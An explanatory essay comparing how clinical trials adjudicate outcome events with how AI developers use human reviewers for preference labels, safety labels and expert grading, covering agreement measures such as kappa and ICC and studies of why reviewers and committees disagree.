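# How reliable human reviewers are as the ground truth for overseeing AI outputs

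## How human review works in drug trials and in AI development

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to tell them which outputs are good, correct or safe. A reviewer is any person whose verdict on a case or an AI output is recorded and used. For example, a reviewer reads a chatbot's answer and marks it "safe". The developer stores that mark as a label and trains a model on it, along with many thousands of others. The label is then ground truth, which means the training process treats it as correct whether or not the reviewer was right.

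Medicine has worked on a similar question for decades. The result of a drug trial often depends on how many patients in each group had a heart attack or a stroke. Seltzer, Turner and colleagues (2015) point out in *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials* that doctors with the same training in the same hospital can honestly disagree about whether one occurred. Trial organisers therefore send suspected events to an adjudication committee, a panel of physicians who classify them using written definitions. The Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) has run such committees since 1998, and its promotional factsheet, *Clinical Events Classification* (2026), reports more than 550,000 adjudications in total.

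### Adjudication in a drug trial

The committee's rules are set before the first case arrives. Seltzer and colleagues want every committee to have a charter that fixes the exact definition of each event, how staff will find cases, what goes into the dossier (the material an adjudicator receives about a case), which missing items make a case impossible to assess, and whether a verdict needs a majority or unanimity. If a hospital reports a heart attack but the records do not meet the charter's definition, the committee does not count it. The patient's own doctor may still have been right to treat for a heart attack, because a diagnosis that is good enough for treatment can fall short of a definition that has to work the same way in hundreds of hospitals.

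A case usually begins when a doctor at one of those hospitals, the site investigator, reports an event. In the diabetes trial behind *Time-dependent event accumulation in a cardiovascular outcome trial*, investigators entered the date of the event and the clinical details on an electronic form. A committee that sees only reported events can reject false ones but cannot find unreported ones. Seltzer and colleagues therefore recommend that staff also search the trial's database for diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results that suggest an event. They also recommend that committees review cases during the trial, because a missing hospital record may be impossible to get a year or two later.

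Staff then assemble the dossier, which may contain laboratory results, scans, and pathology and autopsy reports, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for trial sponsors, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). In some trials, adjudicators read an account that staff have compiled from several sources. In STRIDE, a study of fall injuries in older people, a specialist nurse reconciled the patient's own account, administrative data and medical records into a single narrative, and a geriatrician checked that it held enough detail to judge. *Protocol for serious fall injury adjudication* notes that neither the nurse nor the geriatrician knew which treatment the patient had received.

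Hiding the treatment is called blinding, and it takes more than deleting the name of a drug. The STREAM trial tests whether older people with several chronic illnesses but no cardiovascular disease can safely stop taking statins. Patients and their doctors know who has stopped, but the adjudicators are not supposed to. *Rationale and design of ‘discontinuing statins in multimorbid older adults’* specifies that staff remove every mention of statins and other lipid-lowering drugs from the documents, along with the patient's lipid levels. A sudden rise in cholesterol would reveal that a patient had stopped. If an adjudicator knew who had stopped and was even slightly more inclined to judge that those patients had had heart attacks, statins would look more protective than they are.

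Two physicians now read the dossier and classify the event separately. Seltzer and colleagues prefer this to a meeting, where one forceful member can sway the others. In REVISE, a trial of the acid-suppressing drug pantoprazole, the committee looks for bleeding in the gut. Its adjudicators first worked through 20 cases together until they agreed on how to apply the definition. After that, one adjudicator reads every case, and a second, chosen at random from the committee, reads it independently. *Adjudication of a primary trial outcome* describes this design.

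Trials differ in what they do when the two physicians disagree. *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, the protocol of a trial of low-dose aspirin, has the two reviewers discuss the case and take it to the committee's chair if they cannot agree. STREAM is more formal. One physician writes out the reasons for a verdict and the other considers them. If they still differ, a third physician who has not seen the earlier verdicts decides alone. REVISE replaces the written reasons with a video call and adds a three-way discussion for cases where the third physician agrees with neither colleague. A chair who has heard both arguments is settling a dispute, while a third physician who has heard neither gives a fresh reading of the evidence. Either way, the statisticians receive one classification per event, and the main analysis does not record the disagreement.

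Regulators encourage adjudication committees but mostly don't require them. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for drug regulators, tells trial sponsors that they "may" set up such committees. If they do, ICH wants members with relevant expertise, managed conflicts of interest, written procedures and documented decisions. Members should typically be blinded, even in a trial where everyone else knows the treatment. FDA's position on blinding seems to have hardened a little. In 2006 it described committees as "typically masked" to the treatment. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision, describes them as "expected to be blinded".

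DCRI's *Clinical Endpoint Classification and Adjudication* (2021) summarizes a workshop with American and European regulators where speakers argued for and against review committees. The cardiologist Scott Solomon said that central review makes classification consistent across countries, which reduces noise that can hide a real effect of the drug. Bram Zuckerman of the FDA stressed bias. Patients and doctors in trials of heart devices usually know who got the device, so someone who does not know has to judge the events. Chris O'Connor, another cardiologist, objected that committees add cost and lack information that was plain at the bedside. Because a committee never meets the patient, it can be perfectly consistent about what the paperwork shows and still be wrong about what happened.

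Not every trial needs an adjudication committee. Seltzer and colleagues advise against adjudicating the standard cardiovascular events in a blinded trial run by cardiologists, who can apply the definitions themselves, but recommend it when the investigators are from another specialty, such as rheumatology. Khan, Usman and colleagues (2023), in *Endpoint adjudication in cardiovascular clinical trials*, see little need for a committee when a trial simply counts deaths from any cause, but a good case for one when it counts heart attacks, bleeding or transient strokes. Controlling who interprets events, and how, helps a trial more when those events require more interpretation.

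### Human verdicts in AI development

AI developers mainly use human reviewers to compare pairs of answers, label outputs as safe or unsafe, grade expert work, and check the verdicts of other AI systems.

Comparisons became prominent through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards outputs people prefer. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a reviewer picks the better one. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method relies on judging an answer being far easier than writing a good one. Reviewers often record how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers generally reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, for example, used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie.

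Those pairs train a reward model, which predicts what people will approve of. It gives each answer a numerical score, r, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the reviewers' actual choices as likely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so the reviewers' choices shape the chatbot indirectly.

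Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. An adjudicator who picked the more convincing of two doubtful heart attacks would be of almost no use to a drug trial. The same kind of judgment is useful for training a reward model, which only has to learn which answers are better than others.

Safety labelling is closer to adjudication. The reviewer sees one request and one answer, and uses a written policy to decide whether the answer is acceptable and, if not, which rule it breaks. Developers use the labels to train filters, teach models when to refuse, and estimate how often a new model breaks the rules. A label used this way is an oversight signal, meaning a verdict on whether an AI's behaviour is acceptable.

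Expert grading covers work that a layperson cannot judge. For example, a physician might score medical advice or a mathematician might check a proof, usually against a list of points that a good answer should contain. The result is often a number rather than a category, which affects how agreement is measured. Finally, developers now give much routine grading to AI judges, which are models that grade outputs in place of a human reviewer, and have people label a sample of the same outputs to check whether the judge can be trusted.

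In AI development, the equivalent of the trial charter is the instruction document that a developer agrees with the company supplying the reviewers. It can run to many pages of priorities and awkward cases. There is also a parallel to the calibration exercise. Lambert describes a typical contract of about six weeks, with a smaller one costing around $500,000, in which the first weeks are spent settling the method and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early data. The big difference is that drug trials are more open to outside scrutiny. Their protocols are often public, and regulators can inspect a committee's procedures, while labelling instructions normally stay within the company. OpenAI published a set in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but later took it down. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book, Lambert describes the whole path from written instructions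 to labels to the finished model's behaviour as largely unaudited.

That secrecy also makes it hard to say how much of the work people still do in 2026. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The shift away from human data is easier to see. Many teams new to the method skip it altogether and either let another model choose between the answers or use an existing reward model.

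Automatic checks have taken over another part of the work. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, run code against tests, or confirm that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. Like death from any cause in a drug trial, these results need no interpretation once the question is fixed. They are also limited in the same way, since checking the first letter of each sentence doesn't show whether the poem is any good.

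People remain the reference where a question has no checkable answer, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. There is a market for such judgements. Lambert reports that Arena, which grew out of a public website where visitors compare answers from two models, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to businesses. According to Lambert, developers also still buy human work for writing prompts and for difficult tasks at the edge of what models can do. When an AI judge replaces a reviewer, its developer still has to show that its verdicts are right, usually by comparing them with a person's.

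### Measuring agreement and error

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each label the same 100 AI answers as safe or unsafe. Suppose also that someone knows the correct label for every answer, which is almost never the case in practice. The numbers are invented.

| Verdicts | Answers | Truly unsafe | Truly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Only Ana says unsafe | 5 | 2 | 3 |
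| Only Ben says unsafe | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Both say safe | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Percentage agreement is the simplest measure. Ana and Ben give the same verdict on 10 + 80 of the 100 answers, so they agree 90% of the time. But if Ben had marked every answer safe without reading it, he would still have agreed with Ana on 85.

Kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that chance alone would produce. Each reviewer marks 15% of the answers unsafe and 85% safe. Two people handing out verdicts at random in those proportions would both say "unsafe" 0.15 × 0.15 of the time and both say "safe" 0.85 × 0.85 of the time, which adds up to 0.745. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement:

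kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what Ben would get if he stopped reading the answers. Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the reviewers. If Ana and Ben had each marked half of the answers unsafe and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. It is therefore risky to compare kappas from two projects with very different shares of unsafe answers.

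For scores on a scale, such as an expert's marks out of ten, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases and not from the raters:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance from raters and noise)

The ICC is close to 1 when good answers score high and bad ones low whoever is marking, and close to 0 when the score depends mostly on who marked the answer. With "unsafe" counted as 1 and "safe" as 0, the variance in the table is 0.079 between cases and 0.050 within them, which gives an ICC of 0.61. This matches kappa because Ana and Ben flag equally often. If one expert always gives two points more than another, some versions of the ICC count the gap as disagreement and others ignore it, so an ICC means little until one knows which version the researchers used.

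These measures capture reliability, which is whether another reviewer would give the same verdict, and they don't use the last two columns of the table. Validity is whether the verdict is true, and measuring it requires comparing each reviewer's verdicts with the truth. With "unsafe" as the positive verdict, the false-positive rate is the share of safe answers that a reviewer marks unsafe, and the false-negative rate is the share of unsafe answers that a reviewer marks safe. Ana's false-positive rate is 5 of 80, or 6%, and her false-negative rate is 10 of 20, or 50%. Ben's rates are the same, so each reviewer misses half of the unsafe answers even though the two agree 90% of the time.

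The table also shows that the second reviewer's "safe" mark adds less confidence than the first. Before review, 80% of the answers are safe. Of the 85 that Ana marks safe, 75 are safe, or 88%. Ben's agreement raises this only to 90%, because 8 of the 80 answers that both of them pass are unsafe.

The second reviewer added little because Ana and Ben often missed the same unsafe answers. Each missed half of the 20. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed the same answer about 5 times. They did so 8 times, and chance alone would produce an overlap that large only about once in ninety tries. Some errors are random, such as a slip of the mouse or an ambiguous sentence that Ana happens to read one way and Ben the other. Systematic errors lean the same way on the same kind of case. Perhaps neither reviewer knows enough chemistry to see that a harmless-looking recipe is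 dangerous. Adding reviewers can reduce random error but does not correct a mistake that all of them make, and Lambert warns that such biases pass straight from the data into the model.

In real projects the last two columns are usually blank. This is a large part of why researchers report agreement so often, because they can calculate it from the verdicts alone. Better evidence could fill in those columns when the question is whether a patient had a heart attack or whether a recipe is dangerous. But there may be no fact about which of two replies is kinder, so validity has to mean something weaker there, such as whether the reviewer's choice matches what the eventual users would want.

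## Writing the question reviewers are asked to answer

How often two reviewers agree depends heavily on the question. Stroke trials show this well because in many of them a doctor at the patient's hospital and a central adjudicator both classified the same events. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) reviewed 12 studies of adjudication in such trials. Three of the questions came from PROGRESS, which tested blood-pressure treatment after a stroke; SOCRATES, which compared ticagrelor with aspirin; and ENOS, which tested a nitrate skin patch.

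| Question | Trial | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the patient die of cardiovascular disease, cancer or something else? | PROGRESS | 88% | 0.79 |
| Was the bleeding major? | SOCRATES | 88% | 0.74 |
| How likely is it that the treatment caused this event? | ENOS | 56% | 0.31 (weighted) |

The doctors in ENOS chose from five answers ranging from "definitely not" to "definitely", and a weighted kappa counts close answers as partial agreement. The review reports 54% agreement, but *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial’s safety results* (Godolphin, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) reports 808 agreements on 1,452 events, or 56%.

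Different trials have different patients and doctors, so the table alone doesn't prove much. ENOS allows a cleaner comparison because the same people judged both the diagnosis and the cause of the same events. They agreed on 88% of the diagnoses, with an unweighted kappa of 0.85, but the unweighted kappa for causation was only 0.20. A diagnosis can rest on scans and blood tests. To decide whether a skin patch caused a patient's pneumonia, a doctor has to imagine the same patient without the patch, which no scan can show. If anything, the ENOS figures overstate agreement, since the adjudicators saw the hospital doctor's report before they confirmed or changed it. The seven trials covered by *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* show a similar gap, with committees confirming 88–99% of reported cardiovascular deaths but only 62–88% of reported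 hospital stays for heart failure.

The list of permitted answers matters too. About three-quarters of the ENOS disagreements on causation were between "definitely not" and "unlikely", a distinction that few people would act on. When Godolphin and colleagues merged the five answers into two, by grouping "probably" with "definitely" and combining the rest, agreement rose to 99% and kappa to 0.54. But most of that 99% consists of events that neither the hospital doctor nor the adjudicator blamed on the treatment. At least one of them blamed it for 32 events, and both did for only 12.

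Overlapping categories cause disagreements that are easier to avoid. Adjudicators in ENOS classified 262 events as pneumonia, and hospital doctors had recorded 37 of those as "chest infection". In those cases, both may have judged the patient's condition the same way but chosen different labels.

### A shared definition that doctors applied differently

A detailed written definition does not guarantee agreement either. The PURSUIT trial tested the antiplatelet drug eptifibatide in 10,948 patients with unstable angina or certain kinds of heart attack, and counted deaths and new heart attacks over the next 30 days. Software flagged 5,005 patients who might have had a new heart attack. Two physicians from a review committee, who did not know which treatment the patient had received, reviewed each case. The committee and the site doctors disagreed about 983 of these patients, or 20%. In 816 cases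 only the committee found a heart attack, and in 167 only the site doctor did.

Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues, in *Systematic adjudication of myocardial infarction end-points in an international clinical trial*, calculated the drug's benefit from each set of verdicts:

| Measure | Site doctors | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks on placebo | 7.8% | 13.6% |
| Heart attacks on eptifibatide | 6.2% | 12.6% |
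| Relative reduction in heart attacks | 20.5% | 7.4% |
| Relative reduction in death or heart attack | 19.0% | 9.6% |

The drug prevented a fifth of heart attacks by the site doctors' count, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.002), but 7% by the committee's count, which could well be chance (p = 0.137). The benefit on the trial's main measure, death or heart attack, remained statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.042).

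The relative reduction shrank mostly because the committee's verdicts raised the heart attack rate substantially in both groups. They added 5.8 percentage points to the placebo group's rate and 6.4 to the eptifibatide group's. If they had added 5.8 to both, the gap between the groups would have stayed at 1.6 points, but the relative reduction would still have fallen to about 12%.

Both sides had the same written criteria, but their counts differed greatly, partly because the committee looked harder, using software that flagged nearly half of all patients. The definition also contributed. Heart muscle releases an enzyme called CK-MB when it is damaged, and a single reading above the normal limit could be enough to count as a heart attack. Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues (2001) reviewed the disputed cases in *Disagreements between central clinical events committee and site investigator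 assessments*. In a third of the cases that only the committee had counted, the patient had raised enzymes but no symptoms and no sign of trouble on the heart tracing. Doctors often call this an "enzyme leak" and are reluctant to tell a patient that it was a heart attack.

Site doctors also made the opposite mistake of reporting heart attacks that the protocol excluded. Of the 167 heart attacks that only they reported, 64 had happened before the patient joined the trial. Many site doctors seem to have judged whether the patient had had a heart attack in the everyday sense, rather than whether the patient had met the protocol's criteria after a certain date.

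Mahaffey and colleagues think the committee's definition may have been somewhat too loose, so that trivial events hid some of the treatment's real benefit, but this seems to explain only a small part of the gap between the committee's result and the site doctors'. When they reclassified 98 cases that only some clinicians would have diagnosed as heart attacks, the relative reduction in death or heart attack rose from 9.6% to about 11%, still far short of the site doctors' 19%. The events that site doctors had missed or dismissed were not harmless on average, either. Among patients whose heart attack only the committee had counted, 5.4% died between 30 days and six months, compared with 2.1% of patients whom both sides had cleared.

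### Replacing a judgement with an observation

Sometimes the best remedy is to ask reviewers an easier question. TRIGGER compared two policies for giving blood transfusions to patients with bleeding in the upper gut. Each hospital followed one policy for every patient, so all its staff knew which treatment a patient was getting. The main clinical outcome was further bleeding, which doctors often diagnose from signs such as vomiting blood or a sudden fall in haemoglobin. Doctors have to judge whether those signs are bad enough to count, and a doctor who favoured one policy might judge them differently.

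An adjudication committee would not have solved the problem. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2014) explains that hospitals could not routinely photograph the bleeding, especially at night, so the committee would have had to rely on notes by doctors who knew the transfusion policy. The trial team therefore decided to count further bleeding only if a doctor saw active bleeding during an endoscopy (an examination with a camera), an operation or a radiology procedure. This definition left less room for bias because a preference for one transfusion policy is unlikely to make a doctor see bleeding that isn't there.

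Some patients were too ill for any of these procedures, so the trial could miss bleeding in patients one would particularly want to know about. Kahan and colleagues expected to lose very few cases and thought the new definition was still well worth using. I would be a little more cautious, because a doctor who knew the policy still had to judge whom to examine.

 

A narrow question can also produce precise answers about the wrong thing. Haemoglobin can be measured objectively, but it can lag behind bleeding, so a patient may lose a lot of blood before it falls. TAPPS, a trial of treatments for fluid around the lungs in cancer patients, relied on a measurement alone only when it was decisive. If an X-ray showed fluid filling at least a third of the space around the lung, the patient's own doctor could order another drainage procedure. Below that level, the doctor had to agree the decision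 with a colleague who did not know which treatment the patient had received. A small amount of fluid can still cause severe symptoms, so a fixed threshold would have failed some patients.

### What reviewers mean by "helpful" and "harmful"

Many questions in AI labelling use words that people understand in different ways. Suppose Ana takes "harmful" to mean that someone could use an answer to hurt people, while Ben takes it to mean that the answer would upset a reader. Of 100 answers, 10 are only dangerous, 10 are only upsetting, 5 are both and 75 are neither. Ana and Ben each flag the 15 that fit their own meaning. They agree on 80 answers, but chance agreement is 0.745, as in the earlier example, so kappa is only 0.22.

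Neither reviewer has made a mistake, and each might repeat the same labels next month, so telling them to read more carefully wouldn't help. The developer has to decide which meaning it wants, or ask about danger and upset separately.

Real reviewers can disagree just as much. In an experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech. The group free to apply their own views reached a kappa of 0.20, and a group with detailed guidelines reached 0.78. A third group, asked the same question as the second but given only a short definition of hate speech, reached 0.15, no better than the group given no definition. People can therefore apply detailed guidelines consistently, but the guidelines could still define hate speech wrongly.

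Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to work out from the labels alone why reviewers differ. Reviewers may differ because one has misread the task, the rules are unclear, or they hold different values. For each reviewer, the method fits a small set of rules that predict their verdicts from features of the conversation, such as "the model changes the subject". To test this, the researchers told one AI reviewer to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules captured the difference.

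They then used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, to compare each person's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' verdicts. Some people had marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot responded well. They had misread the task, which was to judge only the response. Others objected to responses the experts had passed, in which the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues blame the policy for these disagreements because it did not clearly settle either case.

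The researchers attribute other disagreements to values. In one conversation, the user insists that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot responds warmly and moves on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call the response unsafe, while older raters were more accepting. But this dispute is also about whether changing the subject is good enough, a disagreement the researchers elsewhere attribute to an unclear rule. They acknowledge that their method identifies what people disagree about but not why, and that the line between ambiguity and values is blurry.

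Rewriting the rule to see whether the disagreement disappears would not settle whether reviewers differ in their values. The hate-speech experiment suggests that people will apply a detailed rule whatever their own opinions, so agreement could rise while the difference in values remained. Someone would also have to choose whose view the new rule adopts.

### Rating one answer or choosing between two

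The format of the question also affects the labels. Developers tend to prefer comparisons to scores, partly because they expect people to find comparisons easier and more consistent. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* with 33 computer science students and 720 pairs of AI answers. The students scored each answer from 1 to 5 for "quality". In a separate session, they compared the answers in pairs, picking the better one or neither and recording how much better it was. Two students judged each pair in both formats.

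Comparisons were no more reliable than individual scores. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the individual scores and 0.43 for the strength of preference. Preferences inferred from each student's scores had a kappa of 0.38, against 0.40 for direct choices.

However, the two formats often produced different labels. A student's scores and direct choice agreed only 60% of the time, counting ties as a possible result. In 12% of cases, the student scored one answer higher and then chose the other. The sets of highly disputed pairs also differed between formats, with an overlap of just 0.25 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. A developer who discards "ambiguous" examples based on one format may therefore lose examples that would have looked clear in the other.

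Some of this could be ordinary inconsistency, since the students did each format only once. Dsouza and Kovatchev also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a student might have thought mainly about accuracy when scoring and about tone when comparing. The results are a reason to doubt that comparisons are inherently less noisy than scores, but a study that defined quality more precisely might find a difference.

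### Splitting a question into parts

A broad question that causes disagreement can be split into smaller ones. The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, does this for the question that did so badly in ENOS, whether a drug caused a reaction. It asks ten smaller questions and adds up points for the answers. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* lists several of them. The score rises by two if the reaction came after the patient took the drug and falls by one if it did not. It falls by one if something else could have caused the reaction and rises by two if nothing else could have.

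Naranjo's team reported that their scale raised agreement between raters from kappas of 0.21–0.37 for overall judgement to 0.69–0.86. Two later studies found no such improvement. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, then tested a flowchart based on the scale and found less agreement with it than with overall judgement (kappas of 0.27 and 0.61). The size of that gap is uncertain because the study had only four raters and 48 cases, and the raters were more used to overall judgement.

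The disagreement centred on two questions that needed clinical judgement, which pharmacists and clinicians answered differently: how likely it was that an underlying disease had caused the event, and whether objective evidence supported the drug as the cause. In a flowchart, early answers determine which questions come next, and about half of the assessments never reached the questions about earlier reactions to the drug. It seems safer to ask every question and record every answer.

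Now take "Is this medical answer safe?" Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for back pain. The chatbot replies that it is fine for a few days with food. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. A developer could ask reviewers the following questions, and name one drug reference for all of them to use:

| Question | How to answer it | Answer here |
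|---|---|---|
| Does the reply recommend or permit a particular drug? | Read the reply | Yes, ibuprofen |
| Does that drug interact dangerously with one the user mentioned? | Look it up | Yes |
| Does the reply warn about the interaction? | Read the reply | No |
| Does any dose exceed the recommended maximum? | Look it up | No dose given |
| Is the remaining risk low enough for the reply to be acceptable? | Judge | No |

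Reviewers should rarely disagree on the first four questions, and a reviewer who gets one wrong can be shown the error. The last question is easy here because the reply gives no warning. If the chatbot had instead written that ibuprofen can increase bleeding with warfarin and that the user should "ideally" check with a pharmacist first, two reviewers could agree on every fact and still reach different verdicts. One might expect most people to skip the pharmacist, while the other thinks that an adult who has read the warning can decide. They would disagree partly about how users behave, which a developer could study, and partly about how much risk to accept, which a drug reference can't settle.

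The developer could also turn that last question into a rule, such as failing any reply that permits an interacting drug without telling the user to speak to a professional first. Reviewers would agree more often, but they would have to fail a sensible reply to a doctor who is already monitoring the patient.

The checklist can also miss dangers. Suppose the user on warfarin has a headache after a fall, and the chatbot suggests a normal dose of paracetamol. A head injury in someone on a blood thinner needs urgent medical attention, but the reply could pass all four factual checks because none of them covers whether the user needs urgent care.

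## Measuring how often reviewers disagree, and finding out why

### Individual adjudicators

Specialists who apply the same definitions to the same documents still disagree on a noticeable share of cases. In the Danish CLARICOR trial, three cardiologists classified every possible event in patients with stable coronary heart disease. Two of them, chosen at random, read each file without knowing the patient's treatment. If they disagreed, the third had to choose the more likely of their two answers. *Good interobserver agreement was attainable on outcome adjudication* (Kjoller, Hilden and colleagues, 2012) reports kappas between pairs of cardiologists of 0.75 to 0.80 for 5,475 non-fatal events and 0.65 to 0.90 for 362 deaths.

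Colleagues overruled the three cardiologists on 4.3%, 9.5% and 6.1% of their verdicts on non-fatal events, and on 12%, 9% and 10% of their verdicts on deaths. Each disagreement ended with one verdict overruled, so if the three shared the work equally, the first two to read each case must have disagreed on about 13% of non-fatal events and 21% of deaths.

The 9.5% measures how often colleagues overruled that cardiologist, which may differ from how often the cardiologist was wrong. The third member of the trio settled each dispute, so a cardiologist who spotted something that both colleagues had missed would also have been overruled. If the paper lists the three in the same order both times, the same cardiologist was overruled least often of the three on non-fatal events and most often on deaths, which doesn't suggest that anyone was generally careless.

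Kjoller and colleagues also checked whether unclear boundaries between categories caused the disagreement. They merged stable angina, unstable angina and heart attack into one category, but agreement hardly rose, whereas merging similar answers in ENOS had removed most of the disagreement about causation. Most disputes in the Kjoller study seem to have been about something else, perhaps whether the patient's symptoms came from the coronary arteries at all.

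Reviewers disagreed more often about causes of death in MOST, a trial in patients with a fault in the heart's natural pacemaker. *Comparing classifications of death in the Mode Selection Trial* (2006) covers all 404 deaths. Two committee members each classified a death as cardiac, non-cardiac or of unknown cause, and chose a more specific cause within that category. They disagreed on 127 deaths (31.4%), with a kappa of 0.60. In 64 of these they disagreed about the broad category, and in the other 63 only about the specific cause. If the trial had needed only the number of cardiac deaths, there would therefore have been about half as many disagreements.

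The full committee then settled the disputes, siding with one of the two reviewers in 85.9% of them and choosing an answer neither had given in the rest, about one in seven. The third cardiologist in CLARICOR, by contrast, had to pick one of the two existing answers.

In MOST, the committee's final verdict on the broad category differed from the hospital doctor's in 10.7% of deaths, but the committee's own reviewers had differed from each other in 15.8%. Some of the disagreement between a committee and hospital doctors may therefore be the ordinary disagreement between any two physicians.

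When an outcome is rare, kappa can be low even though reviewers almost always agree. In *Classifying COVID-19 hospitalizations in epidemiology cohort studies*, second reviewers checked 139 of 1,237 hospital stays. Kappa was only 0.60 for whether COVID-19 had caused a heart attack, and at least 0.85 for every other outcome. Yet the reviewers agreed about heart attacks in 132 of 137 stays. Both reviewers found a heart attack in four stays, and only one reviewer did in another five. The kappa therefore depends heavily on these nine stays, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.28 to 0.92.

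### Two committees judging the same trial

A committee's final verdict might be steadier than a single physician's, because at least two people have usually read the file and settled their differences. The TECOS trial offers a rare test of this. It gave 14,671 people with type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease either sitagliptin or a placebo, and DCRI ran the adjudication. Some related drugs had raised concerns about heart failure, and after feedback from the FDA, the manufacturer, Merck, hired a second academic organisation, the TIMI Study Group, to judge the possible heart-failure hospitalisations again.

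TIMI's physicians did not know which treatment a patient had received or what DCRI had decided, and they used the same definition of a hospitalisation for heart failure. Scirica, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)*, compare the two sets of verdicts on 998 cases:

| | TIMI: heart failure | TIMI: not heart failure | Total |
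|---|---|---|---|
| DCRI: heart failure | 590 | 102 | 692 |
| DCRI: not heart failure | 71 | 235 | 306 |
| Total | 661 | 337 | 998 |

The committees agreed on 590 + 235 = 825 cases, or 82.7%. Both said "heart failure" about two-thirds of the time, which makes chance agreement high:

chance agreement = (692 × 661 + 306 × 337) / 998² = 0.563

kappa = (0.827 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) = 0.60

This matches the kappa between individual reviewers in MOST. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two trials asked different questions about different patients, but committee verdicts are clearly also subject to the disagreements found between individuals.

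DCRI counted 692 hospitalisations and TIMI counted 661, a difference of only 31, even though the committees disagreed about 173 cases. The totals were close because disagreements in opposite directions largely cancelled out. That is fine if only the total matters, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular patient had heart failure.

Scirica and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. The two reviews were more than five years apart, and TIMI could ask hospitals for more documents, so in many cases its physicians had clinical information that DCRI's had lacked. DCRI had also used an algorithm for part of the work, whereas TIMI's physicians read every case. Some patients had several illnesses and no obvious main reason for being in hospital. Two committees can also share a definition but develop different conventions for hard cases. For example, one might routinely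 count a patient who arrives with both pneumonia and fluid on the lungs, while the other counts such a patient only if heart failure was clearly the main problem.

They add that there is no way to tell which committee was right when the two disagreed. TIMI's verdict is more credible where it relied on extra documents, but reviewers still had to interpret those documents. We also can't tell how many of the 173 disagreements came from new documents and how many from different conventions, because the documents, the reviewers and the procedure all changed at once.

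The team that re-adjudicated RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, tried to separate some of these causes. The FDA required the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, to commission the re-adjudication after a review in 2010, and this time DCRI was the second committee. Scirica and colleagues report that the old and new verdicts disagreed in 21% of cases. Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, in *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*, explain that staff marked which information was new, so the team could compare verdicts based on the original file with verdicts based on the fuller one. Physicians also judged every event by both the original definition and a newer one from the FDA. For heart attacks, however, a different pair of physicians applied each definition, so some of the difference between the two results could come from the physicians rather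 than the definitions.

New information was hard to get by then. DCRI sent hospitals 197 queries about suspected deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Hospitals ignored 74, said they had nothing more for 81, and supplied additional data for only 42.

### Three psychiatrists and a shared rubric

Experts who judge AI outputs often have less to rely on than an adjudication committee, because their profession has no settled definition of a good chatbot response. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four AI models to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders. The psychiatrists practised with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, then worked separately without knowing which model had written which response. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities,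 including "boundaries", which was how clearly the response acknowledged the limits of what an AI can do.

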